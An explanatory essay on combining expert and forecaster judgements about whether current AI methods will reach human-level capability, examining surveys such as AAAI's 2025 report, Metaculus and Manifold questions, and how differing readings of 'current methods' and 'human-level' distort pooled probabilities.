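# Pooling Expert Forecasts of Whether Current AI Methods Will Reach Human-Level Capability

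## What is being forecast, and why combine many judgements?

A sufficiency forecast is a probability that the artificial intelligence (AI) methods in use at the time of asking are enough to reach human-level capability. Existing machine learning would be enough if it could get there with more computing power, more data and the usual small improvements, without anyone first having to discover something new. Human-level capability is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide range of tasks. One much-discussed route to AGI is scaling, which means giving an existing kind of AI system more computing power, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) without changing its basic design.

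No experiment today can settle whether current AI methods will reach human-level capability, but surveys and forecasting sites have collected many opinions on the question over roughly a decade. Statisticians can combine many people's forecasts into a pool, which is a single probability, or a single distribution over years, that represents the group.

Whether current methods will suffice affects where research money should go. If they will, the remaining obstacles are mostly chips, electricity and data, and a public funder gains little by paying for approaches that companies have neglected. If they won't, those neglected approaches are a sensible place to look for the missing piece. Governments face a similar choice about how soon to prepare, and for what. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review drafted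 mostly by language models under human direction, identifies three disputes that drive disagreement about advanced AI: the limits of scaling and current approaches, how fast AI's capabilities will climb, and how fast it will spread through the economy. The review also argues that decision-makers who are given a 20% chance of some event learn little about whether a given course of action would change that chance. A forecast of whether current methods suffice is slightly more useful in this respect than a forecast of a date, because a funder who learns that AGI probably needs a new idea has some guidance on which research to fund.

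Forecasters also give timelines, which are estimates of how long AI will take to reach some milestone. *My AI Opinions*, a blogger's list of personal forecasts on Astral Codex Ten, gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. One reason for the later dates is that existing AI may be fundamentally unsuited to some jobs in a way that its other weaknesses currently hide.

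Forecasts of AI timelines shifted again in November 2026. METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported that development at the AI company Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, as measured by test scores, mostly because AI models were helping. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), several prominent people in AI safety responded with much more urgent warnings, although Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence and outsiders could not check it. Even if the doubling were confirmed, it would not settle whether current methods are enough to reach human-level capability. Researchers might find a missing idea sooner, or they might just reach the limit of current methods sooner.

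### Current methods in late 2026

The leading AI systems of late 2026 are mostly built in the same way. A developer starts with a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of parameters rather than hand-written rules. The developer pre-trains the network on huge quantities of text, code and images, using an automatic procedure that adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts the data better. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Engineers then connect the model to ordinary software that lets it search the web, run code, keep notes and work through long jobs in many steps. This approach is part of deep learning, the broader family of methods that use neural networks with many layers.

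However, "current methods" has no fixed meaning. It covers more in 2026 than it did in 2020, because long reinforcement-learning runs on reasoning problems and elaborate software around the model became standard only in the last few years. Two people who answer in the same month may also count different methods as current.

### Degrees of belief

A probability that current methods will reach AGI expresses a degree of belief, meaning how strongly one person expects it to happen given what they know. It can't be checked the way a weather forecaster can check a 70% chance of rain, by counting how many of a hundred such days were wet, because the question will be settled only once. Someone whose probability is 70% should be equally willing to buy or sell, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if current methods turn out to be enough. Two people can hold different probabilities without either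 having made a mistake, since they may have seen different evidence.

A yes-or-no opinion loses most of this. A researcher at 55% and another at 95% both tick "yes". The share of people who give an answer can also be mistaken for a probability. Suppose that ten researchers each put 40% on current methods being enough. If a survey asks only whether they expect success, all ten will answer no, and a headline could truthfully say that 100% of the experts expect current methods to fall short, even though each of them gives those methods a 40% chance. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 people in which 52.4% of researchers said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. That figure is also a share of people, and we don't know how sure each of them was.

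The share of experts who hold a view can still matter for decisions when experts disagree. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts for non-experts, gives the example of an airplane that 30% of experts expect to explode and 70% do not. A passenger would be making a mistake to ignore the risk because the experts had reached no consensus.

### Why average at all

One reason to combine many judgements is that it is hard to identify a single excellent forecaster. According to 80,000 Hours, there are no experts who can say when AGI will arrive, only groups with different weaknesses: company leaders see the next models first but have reasons to hype them, published researchers understand the technology but have no particular skill at forecasting, and practised forecasters have their track records in near-term politics and economics. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues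 similarly note in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the researchers they surveyed are experts in AI research, not in predicting it. Track records would help identify good forecasters, but Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to establish them.

Some of the people best placed to forecast AI progress are reluctant to do so. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) attributes the caution of academic AI researchers to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for having promised too much. But in the paper's account of recent history, some approaches have worked much better than researchers expected.

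The argument for asking experts anyway is that decisions must be made before the answer is known. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, defends its survey methods in its *FAQ*. The *FAQ* argues that every policy already relies on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision. It also warns readers to treat the numbers as rough estimates. This modest claim is convincing as far as it goes, but it does not explain why anyone should average the guesses instead of listing them all.

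One reason to combine judgements is that their average can be more accurate than a typical individual answer. Suppose a perfectly careful reading of all the evidence would support a probability of 60%, and four people answer 45%, 55%, 75% and 85%. They miss by 15, 5, 15 and 25 percentage points, an average of 15. The plain average of their answers is 65%, which misses by only 5 because the two low answers partly offset the two high ones. The person who said 55% did equally well alone, but nobody could have known beforehand who that would be.

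Now suppose that all four have watched the same impressive demonstration and given it too much weight. They answer 70%, 75%, 85% and 90%, missing by 20 points on average. Their average answer, 80%, also misses by 20 points, so averaging has not helped. The average answer never misses by more than the individuals do on average, and it misses by less only when some of them err high and others err low. Even a large crowd may not meet that condition if its members have all read the same papers.

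### Who answers, and how

Four sources of forecasts come up again and again in this literature.

AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, surveys researchers who publish in leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds: 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. In 2023 the project wrote individually to around 20,000 authors, offered them payment, kept the invitation vague about the topic, and got answers from 15%. To keep the survey short, it sends most questions to a random fraction of the respondents. For questions about dates, half of those asked are given three years and estimate a probability for each, and the other half are given three probabilities and estimate a year for each. Grace and colleagues then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and average the curves. The main milestone they ask about is high-level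 machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

The results of the 2024 round were published in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. The survey went to 19,874 addresses, and 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The organisers think that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less in the venues from which the survey draws its names. This matters for a question about current methods because those researchers work with the newest versions.

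The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, started in June 2025. It questions a standing panel, so the institute can track how the same people change their minds. At the outset the experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also had 60 superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Panelists give numbers and explain their reasons in writing. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analyse 1.7 million words of these explanations, and they find that the spread in the experts' forecasts comes about equally from each expert's own uncertainty and from disagreement between experts. Consulting a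 single panelist would not reveal that disagreement.

LEAP prefers questions that events can settle. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts vague claims about AGI with the question of when self-driving cars will account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips. The question of whether current AI methods will reach human-level capability is also fairly vague. Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round in which the panel was asked when AGI would arrive and what would enable or block it.

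Even professional organisers can confuse the share of people who give an answer with a probability. An early LEAP question asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. The average expert predicted 23%. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of the scenario itself, then returned to the question's wording after criticism.

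The same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. Superforecasters and subject specialists first forecast alone, then argued in teams to change one another's minds, and revised their numbers. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters answered questions about AGI. They answered before ChatGPT's release, which led many other people to shorten their timelines.

Metaculus is a public forecasting website where anyone with an account can enter a probability or a date, argue in the comments, and change their forecast while the question is open. The site combines the entries into a running "community prediction". One of its questions on the arrival of AGI has drawn nearly 2,000 responses. 80,000 Hours credits the site with good results on near-term political and economic events, but suspects that its AGI forecasters are unusually keen on AI. If so, the Metaculus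 crowd and the AI Impacts sample differ in makeup as well as forecasting skill, since the Metaculus crowd has too many enthusiasts and the AI Impacts sample has too few people from the leading AI companies.

### The 76% and the 95%

In a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Barnett had asked users of the site Metaculus a similar-sounding question, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, and the median probability among the 267 who answered was 95%.

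Three quarters of the researchers expect "scaling up current approaches" to fail, while a crowd of forecasters is nearly certain that "deep learning" will succeed. Both could be right, because the first figure is a share of people, the second is a probability, and "scaling up current approaches" is much narrower than "deep learning". Whether these differences explain the whole gap depends on exactly what question each group answered.

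## What have experts and forecasters answered when asked directly?

The 76% figure comes from a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher who was then the society's president, recruited 24 experienced researchers for the project, which ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and covered 17 topics, including reasoning, hardware and AGI. They also invited the whole AAAI community to fill in a questionnaire on the same topics, and 475 people did. About 67% of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. Just over half of the respondents came from North America, and about 20% were students.

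Seventy-six percent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. These labels had no probabilities attached, but the median respondent presumably had one below 50% in mind.

TechFinitive's *Today's large language models may never be good enough* also reports that when respondents had to choose a priority, 77% preferred building AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. Most (82%) wanted AGI to be publicly owned, and seven in ten opposed halting AGI research for the sake of safety. If the same people answered each question, at least 46% of them both doubted that scaling would work and opposed halting AGI research.

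### How many people the 76% describes

The 76% figure very probably covers only some of the survey's 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world), and 36% answered those on public perceptions of AI. News reports nevertheless usually give the figure as 76% of 475 people, as Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* does. TechFinitive gives three-quarters of the same total.

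The ethics chapter gives no such share, but its percentages suggest one. In that chapter, 49.38% of respondents named responsibility as a pressing problem. No whole number out of 475 gives 49.38%, but 79 out of 160 does, and a group of 160 also fits the chapter's 58.75%, 71.88% and 76.25%. So about a third of the 475 probably answered the ethics questions. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in the same range as for the other topics, the 76% describes between about 150 and 260 people.

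People who choose to answer questions about AGI may differ from people who skip them. If 160 people answered and the other 315 would have split evenly, the share of doubters in the whole sample would have been 59%. If believers in scaling were especially keen to answer, the share could have been higher than the 76% among those who answered.

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who chaired the report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, warns readers about this kind of self-selection. Of the people who took his chapter's questions, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality, and 74% thought that hype was steering research. The chapter also reports 59% support for a public collection of predictions about AI, but its breakdown of 40% who agreed and 29% who strongly agreed adds up to 69%. The mistake is small, but it's a reason not to rely on the last digit of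 any percentage in the survey.

Some reporters changed the claim as well as the number of people behind it. Live Science replaced "current AI approaches" with large language models (LLMs), the text-trained networks behind chatbots, which are only one of those approaches. Gizmodo reported in *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* that a panel of hundreds of researchers thought the field was pursuing AGI the wrong way. The panel had 24 members, and the hundreds were questionnaire respondents.

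### Whether neural networks are enough by themselves

Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a November 2025 article reprinted from *Nature*, reports that the "vast majority" of the AAAI members who answered said neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence. Most also thought it would require extensive use of symbolic AI, an older approach in which programmers write explicit facts and logical rules and the computer draws conclusions from them.

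The "heavy dose" most likely refers to a survey question that asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require. AAAI reports that 61.8% of respondents answered 50% or more, including 24.8% who answered 75% or more. The other 38.2% answered 25% or less. It is therefore fair to say that "most" respondents supported a heavy dose. The "vast majority" who doubted that neural networks alone would be enough would have to include many of the 38.2%, who thought a small symbolic component would be enough.

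This result is weaker evidence than the 76%. It concerns reasoning, which is one part of human-level capability, and there is no agreed way to measure what percentage of an AI system is symbolic. The respondents had also chosen to answer the reasoning questions, and 79% of them said reasoning was relevant to their own research. Researchers who have spent years on symbolic reasoning had an obvious motive to choose that topic.

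### The 2022 survey of language researchers

An earlier survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), asked about scaling more precisely. In May and June 2022, it asked people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, whether they agreed with a series of contested statements. One was that, given all the computing power and data "that could come to exist this century", "scaled-up implementations of established existing ..." would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP".

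Only 17% of respondents agreed with the statement about scaling, including those who agreed weakly. The options were agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree and disagree, and the organisers told respondents with only a slight leaning to pick one of the weak options. The other 83% therefore thought the statement more likely false than true, though some may have leaned only slightly that way.

Respondents could also say that a question was ill-posed, that they knew too little to answer, or that they preferred not to. Michael and colleagues excluded these replies when they calculated the percentages. The replies made up less than 20% of responses on every question, so including them would have lowered the 17% only slightly, to about 14% at the lowest.

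Michael and colleagues based their results on 327 of the 480 people who completed the survey, counting only those who had written at least two papers in the field's main venues over the previous three years. They estimate that 6,323 researchers met that condition, so about 5% of the target group took part. Americans were over-represented and Asian researchers under-represented, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter. About 73% worked in universities, a slightly larger share than in the AAAI survey.

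After giving their own views, respondents made a meta-prediction of how the other respondents would answer. For each statement, they chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, for the share who would agree. Michael and colleagues averaged these predictions, treating each as the midpoint of its range. On scaling, the average prediction was a nearly even split, with 47% agreeing, but the real figure was 17%. This 30-point error was the largest in the survey.

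Even so, 57% of the same respondents agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. And 51% thought that some important problems would require strong assumptions designed by experts, such as built-in grammar or symbolic rules. Since 83% rejected the scaling statement, roughly a third of respondents must have thought that scaling would fall short but that expert-designed assumptions weren't necessary. Some of them presumably expected a better learning method.

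These answers are now mainly of historical interest, because the most advanced systems that Michael and colleagues mention, the language models GPT-3 and PaLM, predate ChatGPT. The statement was also a strong one, since a single important language problem that scaling could not solve would make it false.

### Polls that asked for probabilities

Forecasters answer Barnett's Metaculus question with a probability, so readers don't have to guess what "unlikely" means. In October 2024, the median forecast was 95%, but the mean was only 84.8% because some forecasters were much less confident. The more confident half of the forecasts must lie between 95% and 100%, so the other half must average between about 70% and 75%. Even the less confident half therefore leaned strongly towards deep learning on average, though some individual forecasts may have been very low.

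The broad wording also helped, since an AGI that relied on a deep-learning technique nobody has yet invented would still count as a yes.

A poll from November 2020 came much closer to asking for a sufficiency forecast. Members of an online forum where people discuss AI risk gave probabilities for three possibilities that excluded one another:

- AGI comes from deep learning with small variations, without further insights on a similar level to deep learning itself.
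- AGI takes one to three more insights of that size.
- AGI takes more than three.

The poll's example of the first possibility was a later GPT model combined with reinforcement learning and scaling, which roughly describes what AI companies went on to build. The poll defined AGI as a unified system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks.

This format has two advantages over an agree-or-disagree question. People who doubt the first possibility have to say how much they think is missing, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. However, participants soon disagreed about what counted as an insight on the level of deep learning. One proposed counting a successor to backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, but not a breakthrough in learning from several kinds of input at once. Another was surprised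 that so many participants seemed to expect more insights of that size, and guessed that they didn't think deep learning was a big deal. Participants could also see one another's answers, so their forecasts were not independent.

In the most recent direct poll, from October 2026, 54 of 103 researchers (52.4%) said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. That would have been a minority view if three of them had answered differently. The result is lower than the AAAI survey's 76%, but the difference doesn't show that researchers have become more optimistic about current methods, because the two polls asked different people different questions. "Needs a fundamental breakthrough" is also a stronger statement than "scaling is unlikely to succeed". A researcher who expects AGI to require several modest new ideas could reject the first and accept the second.

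### Missing abilities

A count of answers doesn't show whether the reasons behind them are good. Much of the dispute about the limits of scaling is about abilities that current systems seem to lack.

According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the AAAI panel identified several such weaknesses:

- Systems struggle to plan over long periods.
- They can't learn continuously, so what a model picks up in use does not become part of it.
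- They lack episodic memory, the structured record of past events that humans have.
- They have gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world.

Someone who is optimistic about every problem on a long list could still expect current methods to fall short. Suppose human-level AI needs five abilities, and current methods have an 85% chance of delivering each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting all five is only 44%.

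The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the five abilities arrive independently. One general improvement might fix several weaknesses at once, as happened when larger language models got better at translation, summarising and programming without a separate research programme for each. If the abilities tend to arrive together, the chance of getting all five could be close to 85%. Much of the disagreement is about whether the listed weaknesses are separate problems or symptoms of one problem.

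Some of the weaknesses have also changed since the panel described them. The software that developers now build around models partly supplies memory and planning, but it helps less with continuous learning. A model can consult its notes on a task, but doing so doesn't make it more skilled at the work. People disagree about whether longer notes would eventually be good enough for most jobs.

### Reliability

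Another reason for doubt is that nothing in a language model's design ensures that each step of its reasoning follows from the previous ones, even though the reasoning is plausible and often right. AAAI's chapter on reasoning contrasts language models with formal methods, which guarantee that a conclusion is correct if the premises are. Engineers use formal methods to verify computer chips, for example.

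The lack of guaranteed correctness in AI reasoning is a serious concern for anyone who wants to have AI run a power station. It is a weaker argument against AI reaching human-level capability, because human reasoning isn't guaranteed to be correct either. The AAAI panel notes that humans find reasoning with guarantees difficult, and only 37.4% of the survey's respondents thought a process must guarantee correctness to count as reasoning.

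Rossi makes a better argument, based on the errors models make. In *Beyond big models*, Brodsky quotes her observation that some models solve problems at gold-medal level in the Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for talented school students, but fail at arithmetic a young child could do. A person who could solve the Olympiad problems could certainly do the arithmetic. Rossi thinks this shows that the models have learned statistical patterns without understanding the concepts. She expects that AGI, if it ever arrives, will combine neural networks with structured reasoning, for example by having a symbolic program check whether a language model's answer makes logical sense.

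The errors show that the models worked differently from people at the time, but not that the errors would survive further training or that human-level performance requires human-like understanding. Rossi works for IBM, which published the interview and is backing combinations of neural and symbolic AI. Her employer would benefit if she were right, just as companies that sell large models benefit if people believe that scaling is enough.

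TechFinitive reports that about 60% of respondents did not expect problems such as false statements to be solved soon, and that 73% thought better accuracy required research on new neural-network architectures. The second answer is in some tension with the call for symbolic AI, since a new neural architecture would still be a neural network and could still be deep learning.

### The bitter lesson

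The best-known argument for scaling is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award. Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building human knowledge into their systems. This helps for a while, but those systems are then overtaken by ones that rely on search, learning and large amounts of computing power. Chess programs built around human strategy, for instance, lost to programs with less human guidance and more computation. Sutton told *Nature* in 2025 that the lesson still applies, and that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element to today's AI is "probably a mistake".

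The Cyc project illustrates Sutton's point. Doug Lenat started it in 1984 to write down common sense as logical statements, such as that a daughter is a child. According to Scientific American, it now contains more than 25 million of them. Other projects have drawn on Cyc, but the flexible systems people use today came from neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who is willing to use either approach, thinks turning common sense into mathematics was almost certainly a bad idea.

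Critics reply that some of AI's biggest successes combine neural networks with symbolic methods. Stockfish, the strongest chess program in 2025, uses a neural network together with a symbolic tree of permitted moves. AlphaGo, the Google system that beat a grandmaster at the board game Go, used neural networks to choose which branches of such a tree to explore. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the most vocal supporters of combining the two, believes the dispute is now being settled in his favour. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called the combined approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn.

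The bitter lesson supports current methods less than its admirers sometimes assume. It is a good reason to bet on general methods that make use of more computing power and to be suspicious of hand-written rules, but it doesn't show that today's network designs and training procedures are the general methods that will reach AGI. Someone could accept everything in Sutton's essay and still expect AGI to need a learning procedure that nobody has found yet.

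The mixed systems are hard to count for either side. Language models in current products already write and run computer code, which is symbolic. If that software counts as part of current methods, then those methods already include some of what Marcus asks for. In that case, even if he is right about the value of symbols, it would not follow that current methods fall short.

### Data and experience

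A more practical objection is that neural networks need too many training examples. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher who worked with Kaelbling, built a system that answers questions about where objects are in a scene, such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. A neural network recognises the objects, and a symbolic program reasons about how they are arranged. Mao says that a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task. The mixed system needs a tenth as many, and it reaches 92% with a hundredth as many.

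This result is good evidence that symbols can reduce the amount of data needed. The pure network also reached 99% when it had enough examples, so the result doesn't show that neural networks can't do the task. It counts against current methods only for skills where enough examples will never exist and simulation or practice can't produce them, which may be true of some scientific and physical skills.

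The AAAI panel's chapter on embodied AI makes a similar argument about the physical world. It argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge writers assume their readers share, and that passively watching video can't teach a system how to act. An agent that acts can test its beliefs about cause and effect by changing something and seeing what happens. Of those who answered these questions, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research.

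Yet the same chapter is fairly optimistic. It suggests that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks for a robot with human-level performance, and finds no intrinsic obstacle so far. It notes that developers already train robots by reinforcement learning over very large numbers of trials, in simulation and in the real world. If robots lack experience, more of the same training on different data might solve the problem. How much this matters depends on whether human-level capability has to include physical work.

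### Whether scaling has stopped paying

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a member of the AAAI panel, argued in 2025 that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had plateaued, and that this had become obvious to everyone about a year earlier, as quoted by TechFinitive. According to Brodsky, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind hold the opposite view, that continued scaling of neural networks could bring AGI within reach.

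Russell's qualification matters because scaling in the conventional sense meant pre-training larger networks on more data, not the long reinforcement-learning runs that have since become standard. The speed-up that METR reported at Anthropic counts against a general plateau, if the report is accurate. But it doesn't refute Russell, because new training techniques can produce progress even if the old ones have plateaued. The last two years look like evidence that current methods are working if those techniques count as part of current methods, and like evidence that the methods of 2024 were not enough if they count as new ideas.

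A few academics have gone further than anyone on the AAAI panel. Johnson describes a commentary in *Nature* by four scholars at the University of California, San Diego, and presents the human-level AI it discusses as already here. If human-level AI exists, current methods were enough to produce it. Johnson mentions a Turing test, in which judges talk with a hidden partner and decide whether it is a human or a machine. In March 2025, researchers at the same university found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the real humans. But a system can pass for a person in conversation without being able to do a person's job, so most definitions of AGI require much more.

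## Do the respondents mean the same thing by "current methods" and "human-level"?

A pollster could count Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, as an optimist or a skeptic about current methods, depending on what "current methods" means. Brodsky counts him among the optimists about scaling. But according to *Are Transformers "the last technology to do all of ML" (before AGI)?*, a question on the betting site Manifold, Hassabis has also said that AGI probably needs one or two more breakthroughs, in areas such as memory and continual learning, and that large models will be a key component of it. These statements are compatible, because he seems to expect today's models to fall short if they are only made bigger but to succeed if something is added.

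### Four readings of "current methods"

The phrase has at least four readings, which run from narrow to broad:

- Scaling alone: today's models, made larger and trained on more data.
- Known methods: the same models, plus any kind of training or tool that developers already use, such as reinforcement learning or software for running code.
- Transformers, with or without new ideas: any system built around a transformer, even if it also needs something nobody has thought of yet.
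- Any deep learning: any system based on many-layered neural networks, even one with a completely new design.

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the network design behind nearly all leading language models. Its main feature is self-attention, a calculation that lets each part of the input, such as a word, affect how the network processes the other parts.

Each reading includes the ones above it. If scaling alone produces AGI, then known methods have produced it too, and so have transformers and deep learning. One person's probability can therefore stay the same or rise down the list, but it can't fall. Suppose a researcher takes it for granted that AGI will arrive and gives these probabilities for how:

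| What counts as "current methods" | Probability | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling alone | 10% | – |
| Known methods | 35% | 25 points |
| Transformers, with or without new ideas | 70% | 35 points |
| Any deep learning | 95% | 25 points |

The remaining 5% is for an AGI that doesn't use deep learning at all. These answers are consistent. The researcher would tick "very unlikely" if the AAAI survey's "scaling up current AI approaches" meant scaling alone. On Barnett's Metaculus question about deep learning, the researcher would match the 95% median. The AAAI phrase could also mean known methods, in which case the researcher would probably tick "unlikely".

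The Manifold question about transformers separates some of these readings. Manifold is a prediction market, where traders buy and sell shares in an outcome, mostly with play money, and the price serves as a probability. Traders put 7% on transformers only needing to be scaled up, 50% on breakthroughs that build on transformers, 5% on another kind of large model, and 38% on a "paradigm shift". That gives 7% for something like known methods and 57% for transformers with or without new ideas.

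The market's probability for deep learning of any kind could be anywhere from 62% to 100%. Its example of a paradigm shift is JEPA, which trains a network to predict an abstract summary of missing data instead of the data itself. JEPA is a kind of deep learning, so some or all of the 38% for a paradigm shift also counts toward deep learning. The market has only nine traders, so its prices are weak evidence about AGI, but they show how much a single group's answer can change with the meaning of "current methods".

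### Will it, did it, or could it?

Organisers also ask about current methods in three different forms. One form is whether scaling will produce AGI. For the answer to be yes, AGI must arrive and scaling must be what produced it. Another form is conditional: if AGI arrives, will developers have built it by scaling? The two probabilities are related as follows, where the vertical bar means "given that":

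P(AGI arrives and scaling produced it) = P(AGI arrives) × P(scaling produced it | AGI arrives)

Someone may think AGI has a 60% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of coming from scaling. They should then answer 30% when asked whether scaling will produce AGI this century, but 50% when asked whether AGI will come from scaling if it arrives this century. Someone who doubts that AGI will ever arrive must give a low answer to the first question, even if they think scaling is the only way to build it.

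The AAAI survey asked whether scaling would produce AGI, which is a narrower question than Barnett's and is in the form that gives lower answers. Both differences would make the AAAI results lower than Barnett's, as they were, even if the two groups agreed about how AI works.

The remaining form is whether current methods could produce AGI in principle. This is a question about possibility, so no similar formula connects it to the others, which are about what will happen. The main constraint is that the probability that scaling could produce AGI must be at least as high as the probability that it will, because anything that happens must have been possible.

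A sufficiency forecast is closest to this last form, as long as "could" is limited to realistic amounts of time and computing power. Current methods might be enough to reach AGI but not get there first, for instance if a company reached it sooner with a cheaper design. The conditional question would then resolve against current methods even though they would have worked.

Manifold has a market in each form:

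- In Manifold's *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?*, traders bet on whether a suitable architecture exists in principle, and the price is 74%.
- In Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, the bet is void if no AGI arrives by 2049, so the price of 44% is conditional.
- In Manifold's *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?*, the answer is no if there is no robotic AGI by 2100, and the price is 29%.

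Dividing 29% by 44% gives 66%, which can't be read as the chance traders give AGI of arriving, because the 29% is for a robot, has a later deadline and uses a looser definition of a transformer. The market on robots also had only eight traders.

### What traders argue about

Traders have an incentive to read the rules closely, so their comments are a good record of what a short question leaves unclear. The market on whether LLMs are capable of reaching AGI resolves to yes if some architecture would "unambiguously" count as both an LLM and AGI, and could run on all the computing power that existed when the market opened. Several traders pointed out that it could hardly ever resolve to no, because even if every LLM that anyone builds falls short, there may still be a better one that nobody has built.

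Another trader proposed setting a transformer's weights so that, run in a loop, it would slowly execute every possible computer program. Some of those programs would presumably be AGIs, so an LLM would technically have reached AGI. The market's creator responded by adding a rule that an AGI must be usefully intelligent, which excludes a system that takes a thousand years to answer a question. The proposal is a bit silly, but it shows that "could in principle" means almost nothing without limits on time and computing power.

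Most of the other disputes are about what an LLM is. Traders asked whether models that also process images and sound count, and whether a system counts if an LLM does the planning inside a larger program that supplies its memory. One compared an LLM in such a system to a car's motor, which is essential but isn't the car. Another thought the answer was obviously yes if "LLM" covered anything trained on language, and left the market because they found the question too badly defined.

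None of this shows up in the price of 74%. A trader who thinks an LLM with external memory will reach AGI might buy "yes" or "no" depending on whether they think the combination counts. A single purchase for 500 units of play money once moved the price from 40% to 65%, so the price can also reflect how the last trader read the question.

### A pool that answers neither question

Suppose a survey asks 100 experts whether current methods will be enough for AGI. Fifty take "current methods" to mean scaling alone and answer 10%. The other 50 take it to mean any deep learning and answer 90%. The linear pool, the plain average of the probabilities, is 50%.

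Nobody on the panel gives either scaling alone or deep learning a 50% chance. The experts may not even disagree. If each had answered both questions, all 100 might have said 10% for scaling alone and 90% for deep learning. Readers would wrongly conclude from the pooled forecast that the experts were unsure, or from the individual answers that they were deeply divided.

A larger survey only makes the wrong number look more reliable. With 100 respondents who split this way, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either side of 50%, and with 10,000 it is less than 1 point. Averaging helps when people make different errors about the same quantity, but these respondents are estimating different quantities.

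The pool depends on how many people choose each reading. If w is the share who have scaling alone in mind, then:

pool = 10% × w + 90% × (1 − w)

If w falls from 70% to 30% between two surveys, the pool rises from 34% to 66% without anyone becoming more optimistic. A shift like this could easily happen, because the methods that count as current have changed since 2020. The median has the same problem, since it would jump from 10% to 90% as soon as broad readers became the majority.

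If the answers form two separate clusters, respondents may have read the question differently. They may also have read it the same way and disagreed, so we can't tell the cause from the answers alone.

### Every task and every job

"Human-level" causes the same problem, and the AI Impacts surveys contain an unplanned test of it. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked 774 researchers when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which they called the full automation of labour. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

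The pooled forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and 69 years later, in 2116, for full automation of labour. This order seems wrong. A surgeon's job is made up of tasks, including switching between tasks and coordinating them, so machines that can do every task can do the surgeon's job. Full automation of labour should therefore become feasible no later than HLMI.

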